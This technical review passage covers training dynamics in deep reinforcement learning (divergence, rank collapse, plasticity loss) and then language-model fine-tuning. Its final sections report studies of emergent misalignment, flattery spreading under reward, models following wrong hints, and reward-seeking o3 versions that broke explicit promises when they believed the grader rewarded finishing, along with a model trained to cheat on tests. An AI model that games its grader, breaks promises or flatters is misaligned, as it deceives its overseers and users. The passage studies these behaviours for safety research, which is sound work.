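The target is r + γV(s′; w), and using the estimate V(s′; w) in it is called bootstrapping. Each update treats the target as a constant, as SimSiam's stop-gradient does, although the next update will use a different target.

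TD learning therefore does not descend a fixed loss. Suppose state A leads to state B, B ends the game, every reward is zero, and the agent stores separate estimates a and b for the two states. The updates move a in proportion to γb − a and b in proportion to −b. If both updates came from one loss, the derivative of the first with respect to b would equal the derivative of the second with respect to a. The former is γ and the latter is 0, so these updates, like BYOL's, cannot come from one loss. According to *The divergence of reinforcement learning algorithms with value iteration and function approximation*, TD methods are true gradient descent only when the target is the full observed return.

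The updates for a and b still converge, because b shrinks to zero and a follows it. But without a loss, there is no general guarantee that small steps make progress. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, identifies this as the root cause of divergence in TD methods.

### Diverging from an exact solution

Tsitsiklis and Van Roy gave the standard example of divergence in 1996. State A leads to state B, B leads back to itself, and all rewards are zero. The estimates share one weight, with value w for A and 2w for B, so w = 0 is exactly right. Van Hasselt, Doron and colleagues (2018), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning and the Deadly Triad*, consider what happens when the agent updates only from A. With γ = 0.9 and η = 0.1, each update gives

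w ← w + 0.1(0 + 0.9 × 2w − w) = 1.08w.

Each update raises A's estimate towards its target of 1.8w, but it also raises B's estimate, and therefore the next target, because A and B share the weight w. After 100 updates, w grows from 1 to about 2,200. A smaller learning rate only slows the growth. Gradient descent on the squared error ½(1.8w − w)², which also differentiates the target, would multiply w by 0.936 at each update, so w would converge to zero.

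An update from B multiplies w by 0.96. One update from each state still multiplies w by 1.037, but two updates from B for every one from A shrink it slightly. An agent that learns from states as it visits them spends almost all its time in B, so its estimates converge. In *Analysis of Temporal-Difference Learning*, Tsitsiklis and Van Roy (1997) proved more generally that, when estimates are linear in the weights, TD learning converges if it samples states as often as the policy visits them in the long run, and can diverge otherwise. Their 1996 example refits w to the targets of both states in every round, which multiplies it by 6γ/5. At γ = 0.9 this factor also happens to be 1.08.

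Divergence of this kind requires bootstrapping, estimates that share weights, and off-policy data, meaning data that do not match the behaviour of the policy being evaluated. Q-learning with a deep network has all three. It estimates a value Q(s, a) for each action a in state s, bootstraps from the next action with the highest estimated value, and usually trains on a replay buffer of past experience.

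Van Hasselt and colleagues tested 336 variants on 57 Atari games, three times each. They limited rewards to between −1 and 1 and set γ = 0.99, so no true value could exceed 100. With plain Q-learning, estimates passed that limit in 61% of runs, often reaching more than a million, but then usually came back down. None grew without bound. Estimates passed the limit much less often when targets came from a target network, a separate copy of the network that changes only occasionally. Deep networks are therefore less fragile than the two-state example suggests. In that example, one extra trainable weight was enough to make the estimates converge after an initial rise. But in the Atari tests, larger networks exceeded the limit more often than small ones, so adding capacity does not always help.

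### Features that lose rank

A network can be damaged even when its value estimates stay bounded. In *Implicit Under-Parameterization Inhibits Data-Efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2020) measured the effective rank of a value network's last hidden layer, defined as the number of largest singular values needed to reach 99% of the sum of all of them. The rank fell steeply after an initial period of learning. On Atari games it often dropped to between 20 and 100, out of a possible 512, and scores generally fell with it.

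The experiments used fixed datasets, so changes in the data could not explain the loss of rank. The rank still collapsed with four times as much data. It also collapsed when the network was restarted from new random weights before each round of fitting, which rules out damage that accumulates in the weights. The collapse stopped when the targets were observed returns instead of the network's own estimates.

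Their explanation starts from early stopping, which makes a fit capture strong patterns more fully than weak ones. This effect is mild in supervised learning. Suppose each fit keeps 90% of one pattern and 50% of another, every state leads back to itself, the rewards contain both patterns at strength 1, and γ = 0.9. Both patterns then have strength 10 in the true values.

| Training | Strength of pattern 1 | Strength of pattern 2 | Ratio |
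|---|---|---|---|
| One fit to the true values | 9.0 | 5.0 | 1.8 |
| Repeated fits to the network's own targets | 4.7 | 0.9 | 5.2 |

Each new target contains the previous estimate, so each round of fitting shrinks the weaker pattern further. Kumar and colleagues proved that this effect lowers the rank in a kernel model, under a simplifying assumption about its matrices.

### A helpful bias that becomes harmful

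Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2021), in *DR3*, found a related problem in the bias that comes from gradient noise. For exact supervised fits under the squared loss, the Hessian trace that SGD with label noise lowers is the sum of ‖∇f(x)‖² over the training examples. For TD learning with a simple noise model, the corresponding quantity is

Σ [‖∇Q(s, a)‖² − γ ∇Q(s, a) · ∇Q(s′, a′)].

The extra term favours solutions in which consecutive state-action pairs have similar gradients. In the last layer, the gradients are the network's features φ, so the features of consecutive pairs become more alike. This makes it hard for the network to raise one estimate without also raising the target. Kumar and colleagues proved that TD learning on fixed features cannot converge if

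Σ φ(s, a) · φ(s′, a′) ≥ (1/γ) Σ ‖φ(s, a)‖².

The two-state example meets this condition when the agent updates only from A, because the left side is 1 × 2 and the right side is 1.11.

In experiments on two Atari games, the similarity between consecutive features kept growing under Q-learning and TD learning. It stayed low under regression on observed returns, and also under bootstrapping that used only the next actions recorded in the dataset. This narrows the 2020 explanation, since bootstrapping was harmful here only when the target used actions missing from the data. The theory predicts this difference because, when every next pair is also a training pair, the penalty on gradient size counteracts the tendency of consecutive features to become more similar.

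Kumar and colleagues also restarted training from a network that played well and had dissimilar features. Its scores dropped immediately and its features became more similar, although the training loss stayed small. Training therefore selected among low-loss solutions, moving from a good one to a worse one.

Their remedy, DR3, adds a penalty on φ(s, a) · φ(s′, a′). They combined it with CQL and REM, two methods for learning from fixed datasets. The table shows normalised scores averaged over long training runs on 17 Atari games.

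| Share of the recorded data | CQL | CQL with DR3 | REM | REM with DR3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1%, random | 43.7 | 56.9 | 4.0 | 16.5 |
| 5%, random | 78.1 | 105.7 | 25.9 | 60.2 |
| First 10% | 59.3 | 65.8 | 53.3 | 73.8 |

These gains are good evidence that similar features do harm, but weaker evidence for the derivation, because nobody knows the true form of the gradient noise and the practical penalty uses only the last layer. Scores with DR3 still fell from their peak during long runs.

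### Overfitting to early experience

When an agent gathers its own data, a poor policy can produce poor data. Nikishin, Schwarzer and colleagues (2022), in *The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained a simulated four-legged robot to run. In one condition, they collected 100 data points, updated the networks on them 100,000 times, and then resumed normal training. The agent had not recovered after almost a million new steps.

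They then tested whether bad data or damaged weights caused the poor performance. An agent that made nine updates per step performed badly, so they gave its recorded experience to a new agent with the same settings but random weights. The new agent quickly approached the best possible performance, so the data had been good enough and the old network had lost the ability to learn from them. In a separate task, an agent made no progress even though it had already reached the goal in about 2% of its attempts.

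Nikishin and colleagues therefore periodically reset some or all layers but kept the replay buffer. The average score over the middle half of runs rose from 0.380 to 0.478 on 26 Atari games, and from 501 to 656 for soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard method, on simulated control tasks. With 32 updates per step, resets more than doubled SAC's performance. Emptying the buffer as well greatly reduced performance. Resets remove what the weights retain from early training, but they cause brief drops in performance, which may be unacceptable for a system in use.

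### Losing the ability to learn

Supervised networks can also lose the ability to learn when their task keeps changing. This loss of plasticity makes new tasks harder to learn, unlike forgetting, which affects old tasks and which Shampoo reduced in the earlier MNIST experiments. *Preserving Plasticity in Continual Learning via Dynamical Isometry* (2026) measures loss of plasticity as the gap between a network's loss on a task and the lowest loss its architecture could reach, so the measure leaves out any loss due to the limits of the architecture.

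Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024), in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, trained networks on thousands of successive tasks, each to distinguish two ImageNet classes. Accuracy reached up to 88% on early tasks but had fallen to near or below that of a linear classifier by the 2,000th, although the tasks had not become harder. In a second experiment, a ResNet learned the 100 classes of CIFAR-100 five at a time. Its final accuracy was five percentage points below that of a network trained from scratch on all 100.

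Their third experiment used PPO, a common reinforcement learning method, to teach a simulated ant to walk. Performance improved for about three million steps and then collapsed, and after 20 million steps the ant failed in every episode. The environment never changed, so the agent's own changing behaviour was enough to cause the collapse. Abbas, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Loss of Plasticity in Continual Deep Reinforcement Learning*, found a similar decline in agents that cycled through a series of Atari games.

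Lyle, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling the Causes of Plasticity Loss in Neural Networks*, showed that several independent mechanisms can cause plasticity loss, so fixing one may leave the others in place.

| Mechanism | Effect on learning | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Inactive units | A ReLU unit that outputs zero for every input passes no gradient to its incoming weights | Reinitialise little-used units |
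| Linear units | A ReLU unit with only positive inputs just copies them, so the network can express less | Layer normalisation |
| Growing weights | The loss becomes sharper and outputs more sensitive to each update | Weight decay |
| Large regression targets | One direction dominates the features, which leaves the problem badly conditioned | Classification-style losses |

Poor conditioning means that curvature differs greatly between directions. If one direction has 10,000 times the curvature of another, the learning rate must be so small for stability that each step of gradient descent removes at most 0.02% of the error in the flatter direction. Lyle and colleagues produced this kind of damage without changing the task during the first stage of training. They trained networks on random targets plus a constant, and the larger the constant, the worse the networks later fitted new targets.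 Value estimates often grow as an agent improves, so reinforcement learning can create large targets by itself.

Sudden changes are especially harmful. Lyle and colleagues replaced between 1% and 100% of CIFAR-10's labels at a time with new random ones, keeping the total number of replacements the same. Changing 1% at a time did little damage, while changing all at once did the most. *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?* (2026) proves that gradient descent can follow an arbitrarily large change of task if the task changes in small enough steps. The proof assumes that the loss curves upwards in every direction near its minimum, which is not true of overparametrised networks.

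### Remedies and what they fix

Dohare and colleagues propose continual backpropagation, which reinitialises a tiny share of little-used units at each step. It kept networks able to learn in all three experiments, though on the ant task it also needed slight weight decay. They conclude that gradient descent needs a source of randomness to keep learning indefinitely. Their results only partly support this, because weight decay without added randomness kept improving accuracy over at least 5,000 ImageNet tasks. On the ant task, however, weight decay alone made the weights too small for the agent to settle on good behaviour.

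Gradient descent also cannot escape some states. If two hidden units have identical incoming and outgoing weights, every batch gives them identical gradients, so neither SGD nor weight decay can ever separate them, though a small random change to their weights can. *Barriers for Learning in an Evolving World* (2025) describes such states mathematically and argues that training well on the current task can lead the weights into them.

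Lyle and colleagues found layer normalisation with weight decay highly effective at preventing plasticity loss, whereas Dohare and colleagues found that normalisation, Adam and dropout made it worse. Weight growth may explain part of the difference. If normalisation makes the output independent of the size of the weights, doubling them halves the gradient and also halves how far a step of a given length turns them. An SGD step then turns the weights only a quarter as far. *Normalization and effective learning rates in reinforcement learning* (2024) proposes repeatedly rescaling the weights to a constant norm to prevent this decline.

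The two groups also measured different things. Lyle and colleagues defined plasticity by how well a network can lower its training loss, while Dohare and colleagues' ImageNet results are test accuracies. *A Study of Plasticity Loss in On-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) found that layer normalisation restored training performance but had inconsistent effects on test performance. Combining it with either shrinking and perturbing the weights or pulling them towards their initial values restored both.

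More recent work applies these ideas to large value networks, which often perform worse than small ones. In *Stable Gradients for Stable Learning at Scale in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Creus Castanyer, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) found that gradients almost vanished in deep networks when targets kept changing. Deep classifiers fitted CIFAR-10 well with fixed labels but failed to recover when the researchers periodically reshuffled the labels.

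Either of two changes to PQN, a recent value-based method, prevented deep networks from collapsing. One added connections that carried the image features directly to every later layer. The other replaced a variant of Adam with Kron, an optimizer that accounts for interactions between weights. Together, the changes raised scores in 90% of 57 Atari games, with a median improvement of 83%. The loss had almost no curvature in the deep networks that failed, and much more in the shallow ones that succeeded. A flat loss can therefore mean that the gradients have vanished, not that training has found a good solution.

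*XQC* (2025) addresses poor conditioning in SAC by combining batch normalisation, weights rescaled to a fixed norm, and a cross-entropy loss that treats value prediction as classification. Condition numbers (the ratio of the largest to the smallest curvature) were orders of magnitude lower with batch normalisation than with layer normalisation. Both methods make it easier for the network to keep up with moving targets, but neither stops the targets from moving or makes the agent explore better. As in pretraining, a new optimizer's benefit depends on tuning, and *When Does Muon Help Agentic Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) recommends judging Muon together with its learning rate, scaling and regularisation.

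### Equations for weights, data and targets

A theory of supervised training can take the data and labels as given and describe only the weights. For value learning with a replay buffer and a target network, even a simple description needs three connected equations:

- Weights: dθ/dt = the average over ρ of [y − Q(s, a; θ)] ∇Q(s, a; θ)
- Data: dρ/dt = κ(ρ_θ − ρ)
- Targets: y = r + γQ(s′, a′; ξ), with dξ/dt = τ(θ − ξ)

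Here ρ is the distribution of experience in the buffer, ρ_θ is the distribution the current policy would produce, and ξ is the target network's weights. The constants κ and τ set how quickly the buffer and the target network follow the current weights. Kumar and colleagues isolated the effect of moving targets by training on a fixed dataset, which sets κ to zero. Supervised learning also sets κ to zero, and it replaces y with fixed labels.

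In its research agenda *Learning Theory*, the UK's AI Security Institute asks whether theories of supervised training can be extended to this joint evolution of policy and experience. It lists the question among those for which it knows of no prior work. But some solvable models cover parts of the problem.

*Loss Dynamics of Temporal Difference Reinforcement Learning* (2023) derives exact average learning curves for TD learning with many fixed features. Setting the discount factor γ to 0 recovers known results for supervised SGD on fresh data, so comparing this case with γ > 0 shows what bootstrapping adds. But the analysis assumes a fixed policy, so the data distribution does not change.

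*The RL Perceptron* (2023) models a changing policy. A student network makes a series of choices, and a teacher network defines the right ones. In one version, the student gets a reward only if all 12 choices are correct. If each choice is correct with probability 0.5, the student is rewarded about once in 4,096 attempts. At 0.9, it is rewarded in about 28% of attempts. A better policy therefore gets more reward signal to learn from, although its choices do not affect which inputs it sees next.

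In *Effectiveness of Curriculum Learning Depends on Reward Sparsity and Competing Optima* (2026), the average updates perform gradient ascent on a single function, the "effective return". The model draws its features from a fixed Gaussian distribution in each episode, so the policy does not affect the data.

None of these models combines changing data, bootstrapped targets and learned features. Deep linear networks gave exact solutions for supervised feature learning, but *Plastic Learning with Deep Fourier Features* (2024) gives theoretical and experimental evidence that they do not lose plasticity. A model of plasticity loss therefore needs nonlinear units. *Plasticity Loss in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a survey, reports that no existing theory can predict when plasticity loss will occur or which remedy will work. It suggests looking for bounds on the rate of plasticity loss that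 depend on measurable quantities, such as how far the targets move, the batch size and the learning rate.

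## Fine-tuning language models with demonstrations and rewards

Fine-tuning adapts a pretrained language model for tasks such as following instructions or solving mathematics problems. Developers usually begin with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to reproduce demonstrations. They often follow it with reinforcement learning, in which the model writes its own answers and a grader scores them. Many of these methods score whole answers and use no value network, so they avoid the unstable estimates of Q-learning. Each update still affects the data used for later training, because it changes the answers that the model writes next.

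### The two gradients

Let π(y|x) be the probability that the model gives answer y to question x. SFT changes the weights in the direction

average over demonstrated answers y of ∇ log π(y|x),

which makes the demonstrations more likely. Policy-gradient training uses

average over the model's own answers y of A(x, y) ∇ log π(y|x).

The advantage A is the answer's reward minus the average reward for the same question. GRPO, a common method for language models, samples a group of answers to each question and also divides this difference by the standard deviation of their rewards. If six of eight answers are correct, and correct answers earn 1 and wrong ones 0, the correct answers have an advantage of about +0.58 and the wrong ones about −1.73. If all eight earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the group has no effect on the weights.

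The two rules therefore differ in where the answers come from and how much weight each answer gets. Training on the model's own current answers is called on-policy training.

### Three possible answers

Suppose a question has two correct answers, A and B, and one wrong answer, C. The model gives each answer a score z, called a logit, and the answer's probability p is proportional to eᶻ. SFT changes each logit in proportion to q − p, where q is the answer's share of the demonstrations. For reward training, *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (2026) derives the expected gradient for each logit as p(r − r̄), where r is the answer's reward and r̄ is the average reward, 0.7 in this example.

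| Answer | Starting probability | Reward | Gradient from rewards | Gradient from an equal mix of A and B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 1 | +0.18 | −0.1 |
| B | 0.1 | 1 | +0.03 | +0.4 |
| C | 0.3 | 0 | −0.21 | −0.3 |

A and B receive the same reward, but A's logit rises six times as fast as B's because the model gives A six times as often as B. One reward step with a learning rate of 1 raises A's probability from 0.600 to 0.675 and lowers B's from 0.100 to 0.097, although B is correct.

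The gap keeps widening. The same derivation implies that gradient flow keeps the difference between e^(−z) for B and e^(−z) for A constant. By the time C has fallen to 1%, A has risen to 96% and B has fallen to 3%, and in the limit A has all the probability.

This outcome also depends on the update rule. Natural gradient ascent measures the length of a step by how much the answer probabilities change, not by how much the logits change. It gives the replicator equation of evolutionary game theory,

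dp/dt = p(r − r̄),

which preserves the ratio between equally rewarded answers. The last column below measures how far each solution is from the starting policy π₀, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence Σ π log(π/π₀).

| Training | Final share of A | Final share of B | KL divergence from the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewards, natural gradient | 86% | 14% | 0.36 |
| Rewards, plain gradient | 100% | 0% | 0.51 |
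| Equal mix of demonstrations | 50% | 50% | 0.71 |

All three solutions are always correct. The data determine their final shares when the model is trained on demonstrations. When it is trained with rewards, the starting policy and the update rule determine which of the equally rewarded behaviours it learns.

Finite samples make rare answers even less likely to survive. A group of eight answers contains no B 43% of the time. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) studied a related problem in artificial worlds where an agent had to switch actions after failing. When GRPO training produced too few groups containing a success, it only strengthened the agent's starting preferences. Above a threshold, the agent learned to switch and did so across many rules. Whether reward training only sharpens existing behaviour may therefore depend on how often it samples something better, although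 the study did not test this in a large pretrained model.

### Why on-policy training forgets less

Fine-tuning a model on one task often damages its performance on others. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, compared this forgetting under SFT and GRPO. They trained a language model with three billion parameters on mathematics, science questions and tool use, and a robot-control model on picking up a can. They did dozens of runs with different settings to compare forgetting at equal performance on the new task. GRPO left older abilities almost unchanged, while SFT substantially weakened them as it improved performance on the new task. The difference was largest in mathematics.

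Shenfeld and colleagues found that forgetting closely followed the KL divergence between the original and fine-tuned models, measured only on the new task. They examined this in a small network that classified MNIST digits as even or odd. Any even digit counted as a correct label for an image of a 4, so many different output distributions were perfectly accurate. They measured forgetting on Fashion-MNIST, which the network had also learned earlier.

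| Measure of change | Share of variation in forgetting explained (R²) |
|---|---|
| KL divergence, original to fine-tuned | 0.96 |
| KL divergence, fine-tuned to original | 0.93 |
| Size of the change in hidden activations | 0.52–0.55 |
| Size of the change in weights | 0.34–0.58 |

In the language-model experiments, KL divergence explained 71% of the variation.

To test whether staying close to the original outputs prevents forgetting, rather than only correlating with less of it, they also changed the demonstrations. They calculated which perfectly accurate labels were closest to the original network's outputs and used these for SFT. The resulting network forgot even less than the one trained with rewards. SFT on answers from the reward-trained network matched that network's results. Reward training therefore seems to help by finding a suitable distribution of answers, which ordinary supervised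 updates can then teach without further forgetting.

Another group had attributed the advantage of reward training to learning from wrong answers. To test this, Shenfeld and colleagues tried an on-policy method that ignores wrong answers and an offline method that uses them. The first behaved like GRPO and the second like SFT, so the advantage came from the source of the answers. The three-answer example helps explain the first result. Weighting correct answers by 1 and wrong answers by 0 gives the same expected gradient, +0.18, +0.03 and −0.21, because subtracting the average reward only reduces noise.

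They also proved that, when rewards are 0 or 1, policy-gradient training converges to the fully correct policy with the smallest KL divergence from the starting policy. The proof assumes a convex family of policies and treats training as alternating between discarding wrong answers, while keeping the proportions of the correct ones, and fitting the policy to the result. In the three-answer example, this procedure leads to 86% A and 14% B. The theorem describes an idealised method, since plain gradient ascent on the logits ends at A alone, but that is still closer to the starting policy than the result of training on the equal mix.

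The experiments used moderately sized models, and Shenfeld and colleagues have no explanation for why a shift on the new task should harm performance on old ones. The starting model also matters, because very long pretraining can make it more sensitive to any later change in its weights.

### Demonstrations, rewards and changed rules

In *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (2025), Chu and colleagues tested whether demonstrations and rewards also lead to different behaviour on changed versions of the new task. In one of their tasks, a model had to combine the values of four playing cards to make 24. The jack, queen and king all counted as 10 during training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the changed version. In another task, the model followed directions through a city, and the changed version replaced absolute directions such as "north" with relative ones such as "left".

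| Text-only task with changed rules | Before further training | After SFT | After reward training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card game | 11.5% | 3.4% | 15.0% |
| Navigation, accuracy per step | 80.8% | 1.3% | 91.8% |

The title is too general for these results. The reward-trained models had first gone through SFT, and without it their answers were too disorganised for reward training to work. The demonstrations also used one fixed set of rules. Lin and colleagues argued later in 2025 that SFT fails in such tests largely because the prompts never vary. When they varied the instructions and added worked reasoning to the demonstrations, SFT matched or exceeded reward training on similar tasks. A model that has seen only one rule for the value of a king can fit the demonstrations without using the rule in the prompt, so the data may account for much of the gap between SFT and reward training.

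### Which weights reward training changes

If reward training changes a model's outputs less, it might also change fewer weights. Mukherjee and colleagues (2025) found that reward training changed only 5% to 30% of a model's weights, whereas SFT changed most of them. The weights changed by reward training were spread across nearly all the weight matrices, and each matrix's update had almost full rank. Training only those weights produced nearly the same model as training all of them.

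Shenfeld and colleagues attribute the sparsity to rounding. Many developers store weights in bfloat16, which keeps only two or three significant decimal digits. Near 0.02, neighbouring values are about 0.00012 apart, so a weight of that size stays the same unless an update exceeds roughly 0.00006. Updates in reward training are often much smaller than that. When they repeated the training with 32-bit numbers, the model performed identically but the sparsity disappeared.

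Hanqing Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *The Path Not Taken*, agree that rounding hides small changes but argue that it does not explain where the changes occur. They propose that on-policy training keeps each change in the outputs small, the structure of the pretrained weights steers the update away from the principal weights, and limited precision then makes the update look sparse. SFT does target the principal weights, which are those most responsible for a matrix's largest singular values. Reward training left the singular values nearly unchanged and barely rotated the corresponding directions. Fine-tuning methods designed around the principal weights therefore worked poorly with rewards.

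The changes may also have a simple structure. In *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models*, Cai, Cao and colleagues (2026) kept only the strongest singular direction of each update and recovered more than 99% of the gain in reasoning. This is compatible with the full rank that the other groups measured, because an update can have full rank even if most of its directions contribute little to performance.

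In *Do We Need Adam?* (2026), Mukherjee and colleagues found that plain SGD matched or beat AdamW in reward training. This suggests that Adam's rescaling, which matters a great deal in language-model pretraining, contributes little once a model is pretrained and learns from rewards. SGD also changed fewer than 0.02% of the weights, but this is weak evidence that it finds a different kind of solution. SGD does not enlarge the steps of weights with small gradients as Adam does, so rounding could erase more of its updates.

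### How one example changes other answers

Both kinds of training also change answers to questions that are not in the batch. Ren and Sutherland, in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning* (2024), describe this effect for a single step. If the model trains on question u, the logits for another question o change by approximately

η K(o, u) (q − p),

where η is the learning rate, and q and p are the target and current probabilities for u. K measures how similarly the two questions depend on the weights. It is the neural tangent kernel again, with one entry for each pair of outputs.

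Suppose a demonstration gives answer B to the first question, with the starting probabilities from the table. Then q − p is −0.6 for A, +0.9 for B and −0.3 for C. If K multiplies these changes by 0.5 for a second, similar question, B's logit rises half as much there, whether or not B is correct. Ren and Sutherland use this to explain one form of hallucination, in which a fine-tuned model answers one question with facts or phrases from the demonstrated answer to another.

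The account also covers training that makes some answers less likely, as in methods that learn from pairs of preferred and rejected answers. A step with η = 1 that penalises B changes the probabilities as follows.

| Answer | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.71 |
| B | 0.10 | 0.03 |
| C | 0.30 | 0.26 |

All the probability that B loses goes to A, which was already the most likely answer, and C loses some as well. Ren and Sutherland call this the squeezing effect. When many such updates in a row penalise answers that the model would almost never give, the effect can make even the preferred answer less likely. They reduced the problem by first running an extra round of SFT on the rejected answers, which makes those answers more likely.

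The formula holds for one small step, and K itself changes during rich training. The formula still helps predict the direction of early changes, but it does not determine which of many possible generalisations a long run will reach.

### Narrow training and broad misbehaviour

Betley and colleagues reported in early 2025 that fine-tuning GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with hidden security flaws sometimes led it to give harmful or hostile answers to questions unrelated to code. They called this form of generalisation emergent misalignment.

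The model could fit the training data in at least two ways, by writing insecure code only or by becoming harmful in general. Later that year, Turner, Soligo and colleagues asked why training finds the general solution. They fine-tuned open models on bad medical advice, which made them misbehave far outside medicine. To get a model that gave bad advice only about medicine, they had to add a KL penalty that kept its answers to other questions close to the original model's.

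For weight changes of equal size, the general solution reached a lower training loss than the narrow one, so it was more efficient. It was also more stable, because random changes to the weights raised its loss less. When training continued from the narrow solution without the penalty, the model moved back towards the general one.

Efficiency connects this result to the minimum-norm theorem. In the earlier linear example with input (1, 2) and target 5, let the first feature stand for bad medical advice and the second for harmful advice of any kind. Fitting the target with the narrow feature alone takes weights (5, 0), with a norm of 5, while the general feature alone takes (0, 2.5), with half the norm. Gradient descent from zero reaches (1, 2). On a non-medical question, where only the second feature is active, the output is then 4 out of a possible 5. A strong general feature therefore receives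 most of the update even though a narrow one could fit the data.

This analogy holds only if pretraining has already made the general feature strong, which still needs explaining. Weight norms and resistance to random changes also depend on how a network represents a function, as the debate over sharpness showed. The drift back to the general solution is the best evidence that the training dynamics are biased toward it, because that evidence relies on neither measure.

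Broad generalisation can also be helpful. In 2026, OpenAI mixed a small amount of data on beneficial traits into a realistic reinforcement learning run. The model became more truthful and more open to correction, and it improved on dozens of separate evaluations of deception, reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored) and harmful advice. These improvements occurred even when the beneficial data came from a single domain. The model was also harder to steer towards harmful behaviour.

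### How traits spread under a reward

Reward training can also spread traits that nobody chose to reward. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, describe the process with an equation that George Price introduced in evolutionary biology in 1970. Let s be the amount of a trait in an answer, such as how flattering it is, and let ω be the answer's probability after an update divided by its probability before. The average level of the trait then changes by

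covariance of ω and s + average of ω Δs.

The first term, selection, is positive if the answers that become more likely tend to have more of the trait. The second term covers changes in the score of a given answer. It is zero for any trait that can be judged from the text alone, because a flattering answer stays flattering whichever version of the model writes it.

In the three-answer example, suppose that A flatters the user and B and C do not. One reward step with η = 1 multiplies the probabilities of A, B and C by 1.125, 0.968 and 0.761, respectively. The covariance between these multipliers and flattery is 0.075, which equals the increase in the probability of a flattering answer, from 0.600 to 0.675. The grader rewards only correctness, but flattery becomes more likely because the most common correct answer also flatters the user.

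Soubki and colleagues first checked the equation on an artificial policy with 512 prompts and 16 possible answers to each. They gave some answers a trait that correlated with quality but did not affect reward. The trait became more common when the correlation was positive and rarer when it was negative.

They then trained a language model with half a billion parameters on multiple-choice arithmetic. Each question came with a hint from "another person", and the reward depended only on whether the answer was correct. The share of correct hints ranged from 10% to 90% across runs. To measure how far hints changed the model's answers, they gave it 512 test questions with two different wrong hints each. When at least half of the training hints were right, the model eventually followed almost every wrong hint. The covariance, summed over the run, closely matched the measured change.

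The match confirms that the sampling method works, but the Price equation is an accounting identity. It describes each step after it has happened, because calculating ω requires the updated model. The artificial policy also isolates hitchhiking better than the arithmetic task does, since following a hint that is usually right is itself a way to earn reward in that task.

Forecasting a trait before training requires an assumption about how selection works. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) estimates that a behaviour present in a fraction π of answers, with average advantage Ā, gains log-weight in each batch in proportion to

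π × Ā.

This has the same form as the logit gradient p(r − r̄), so a behaviour found in 40% of answers gains four times as fast as an equally advantageous one found in 10%. The report compared predicted and actual gains across 318 post-training runs. A behaviour's frequency after SFT and its advantage together predicted gains better than frequency alone, and some behaviours became much more or less common during reward training. Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* likewise finds that common behaviours tend to get further ahead, and uses this to argue for shaping a model's alignment before reward training begins.

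### Reward-seeking

One trait that could spread in this way is reward-seeking, where a model's behaviour depends on what it expects its grader to reward. While the grader rewards what the developers want, a reward-seeking model behaves just like one that follows their intentions. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) distinguished the two kinds of model by changing what a model had learned about its grader. They fine-tuned two copies of the same model on invented documents. One copy's documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task and company leaders who prefer honesty, and the other copy's documents reversed these preferences. They then gave both copies coding tasks that could be finished only by breaking an explicit promise.

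They applied this test to versions of OpenAI's o3 from a run that trained capabilities with rewards and included no safety training.

| Stage of reward training | Promise broken, grader rewards finishing | Promise broken, grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The effect of the grader's supposed preference grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. The average over 14 coding evaluations showed a similar trend, though its strength varied between them. When the documents contrasted two authorities other than the grader, their effect stayed about the same throughout training, which is evidence against the explanation that later versions respond more strongly to any new information. In a separate experiment, after training that taught the open model gpt-oss-120b to cheat on tests, its average shift towards the grader's preference rose from 33 to 86 percentage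 points.

The result does not hold for every model. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (December 2026) tried to replicate it with Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reward training, and found no such effect. The two projects used different models and reward training, so the failed replication does not refute the o3 result, but it shows that training on automatically checked answers does not always make a model seek reward.

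The variety of training tasks might account for some of the difference. A trick that works in only one environment gains weight only there, while a general strategy, such as working out what the grader rewards, can gain weight in all of them. Suppose a specific trick starts at 10% and the general strategy at 0.1%, and both earn full reward. Suppose also that a training run adds 5 to the log-weight of the general strategy, and that the specific tricks split the same total equally.

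| Number of environments | Probability of specific trick ÷ probability of general strategy |
|---|---|
| 1 | 100 |
| 2 | 8.2 |
| 10 | 1.1 |
| 20 | 0.9 |

The total amount of training is the same in every row. *Physics of RL* reaches a similar conclusion with a more detailed toy model. Even when reward-seeking starts out very rare, it comes to dominate if there is enough variety. The boundary between the cases where it dominates and those where it doesn't is roughly a straight line when both the starting probability and the variety are plotted on logarithmic scales.

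Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., 2026) introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a formal framework for comparing and testing such arguments. It splits the change in how often a trait appears into the contributions of separate training pressures, so that researchers can measure which pressure is making a harmful trait more common and intervene on it. Van der Weij and colleagues tested it on several models and reinforcement learning pipelines.

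If varied training favours reward-seeking, as the toy models suggest, it complicates safety training. Developers often add variety to stop a model from relying on narrow tricks, but a model that correctly anticipates every grader earns full reward in the added environments too. Højmark and colleagues make the related point that rewards cannot separate a reward-seeking model from one that follows its developers' intentions unless some training tasks make the two behave differently.

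### Can optimizer choices affect deception?

AISI asks which choices of optimizer and architecture most strongly favour helpful or deceptive behaviour. It also asks whether different training conditions reliably produce different kinds of model, and whether researchers could detect the change during a run, perhaps with the local learning coefficient. Finally, it asks how quickly models forget safety constraints during repeated fine-tuning, and whether theory can set an upper limit on that rate. Shenfeld and colleagues' result may be a starting point for this last question because it predicts forgetting from measurements on the new task alone, but it is an empirical pattern rather than an upper limit.

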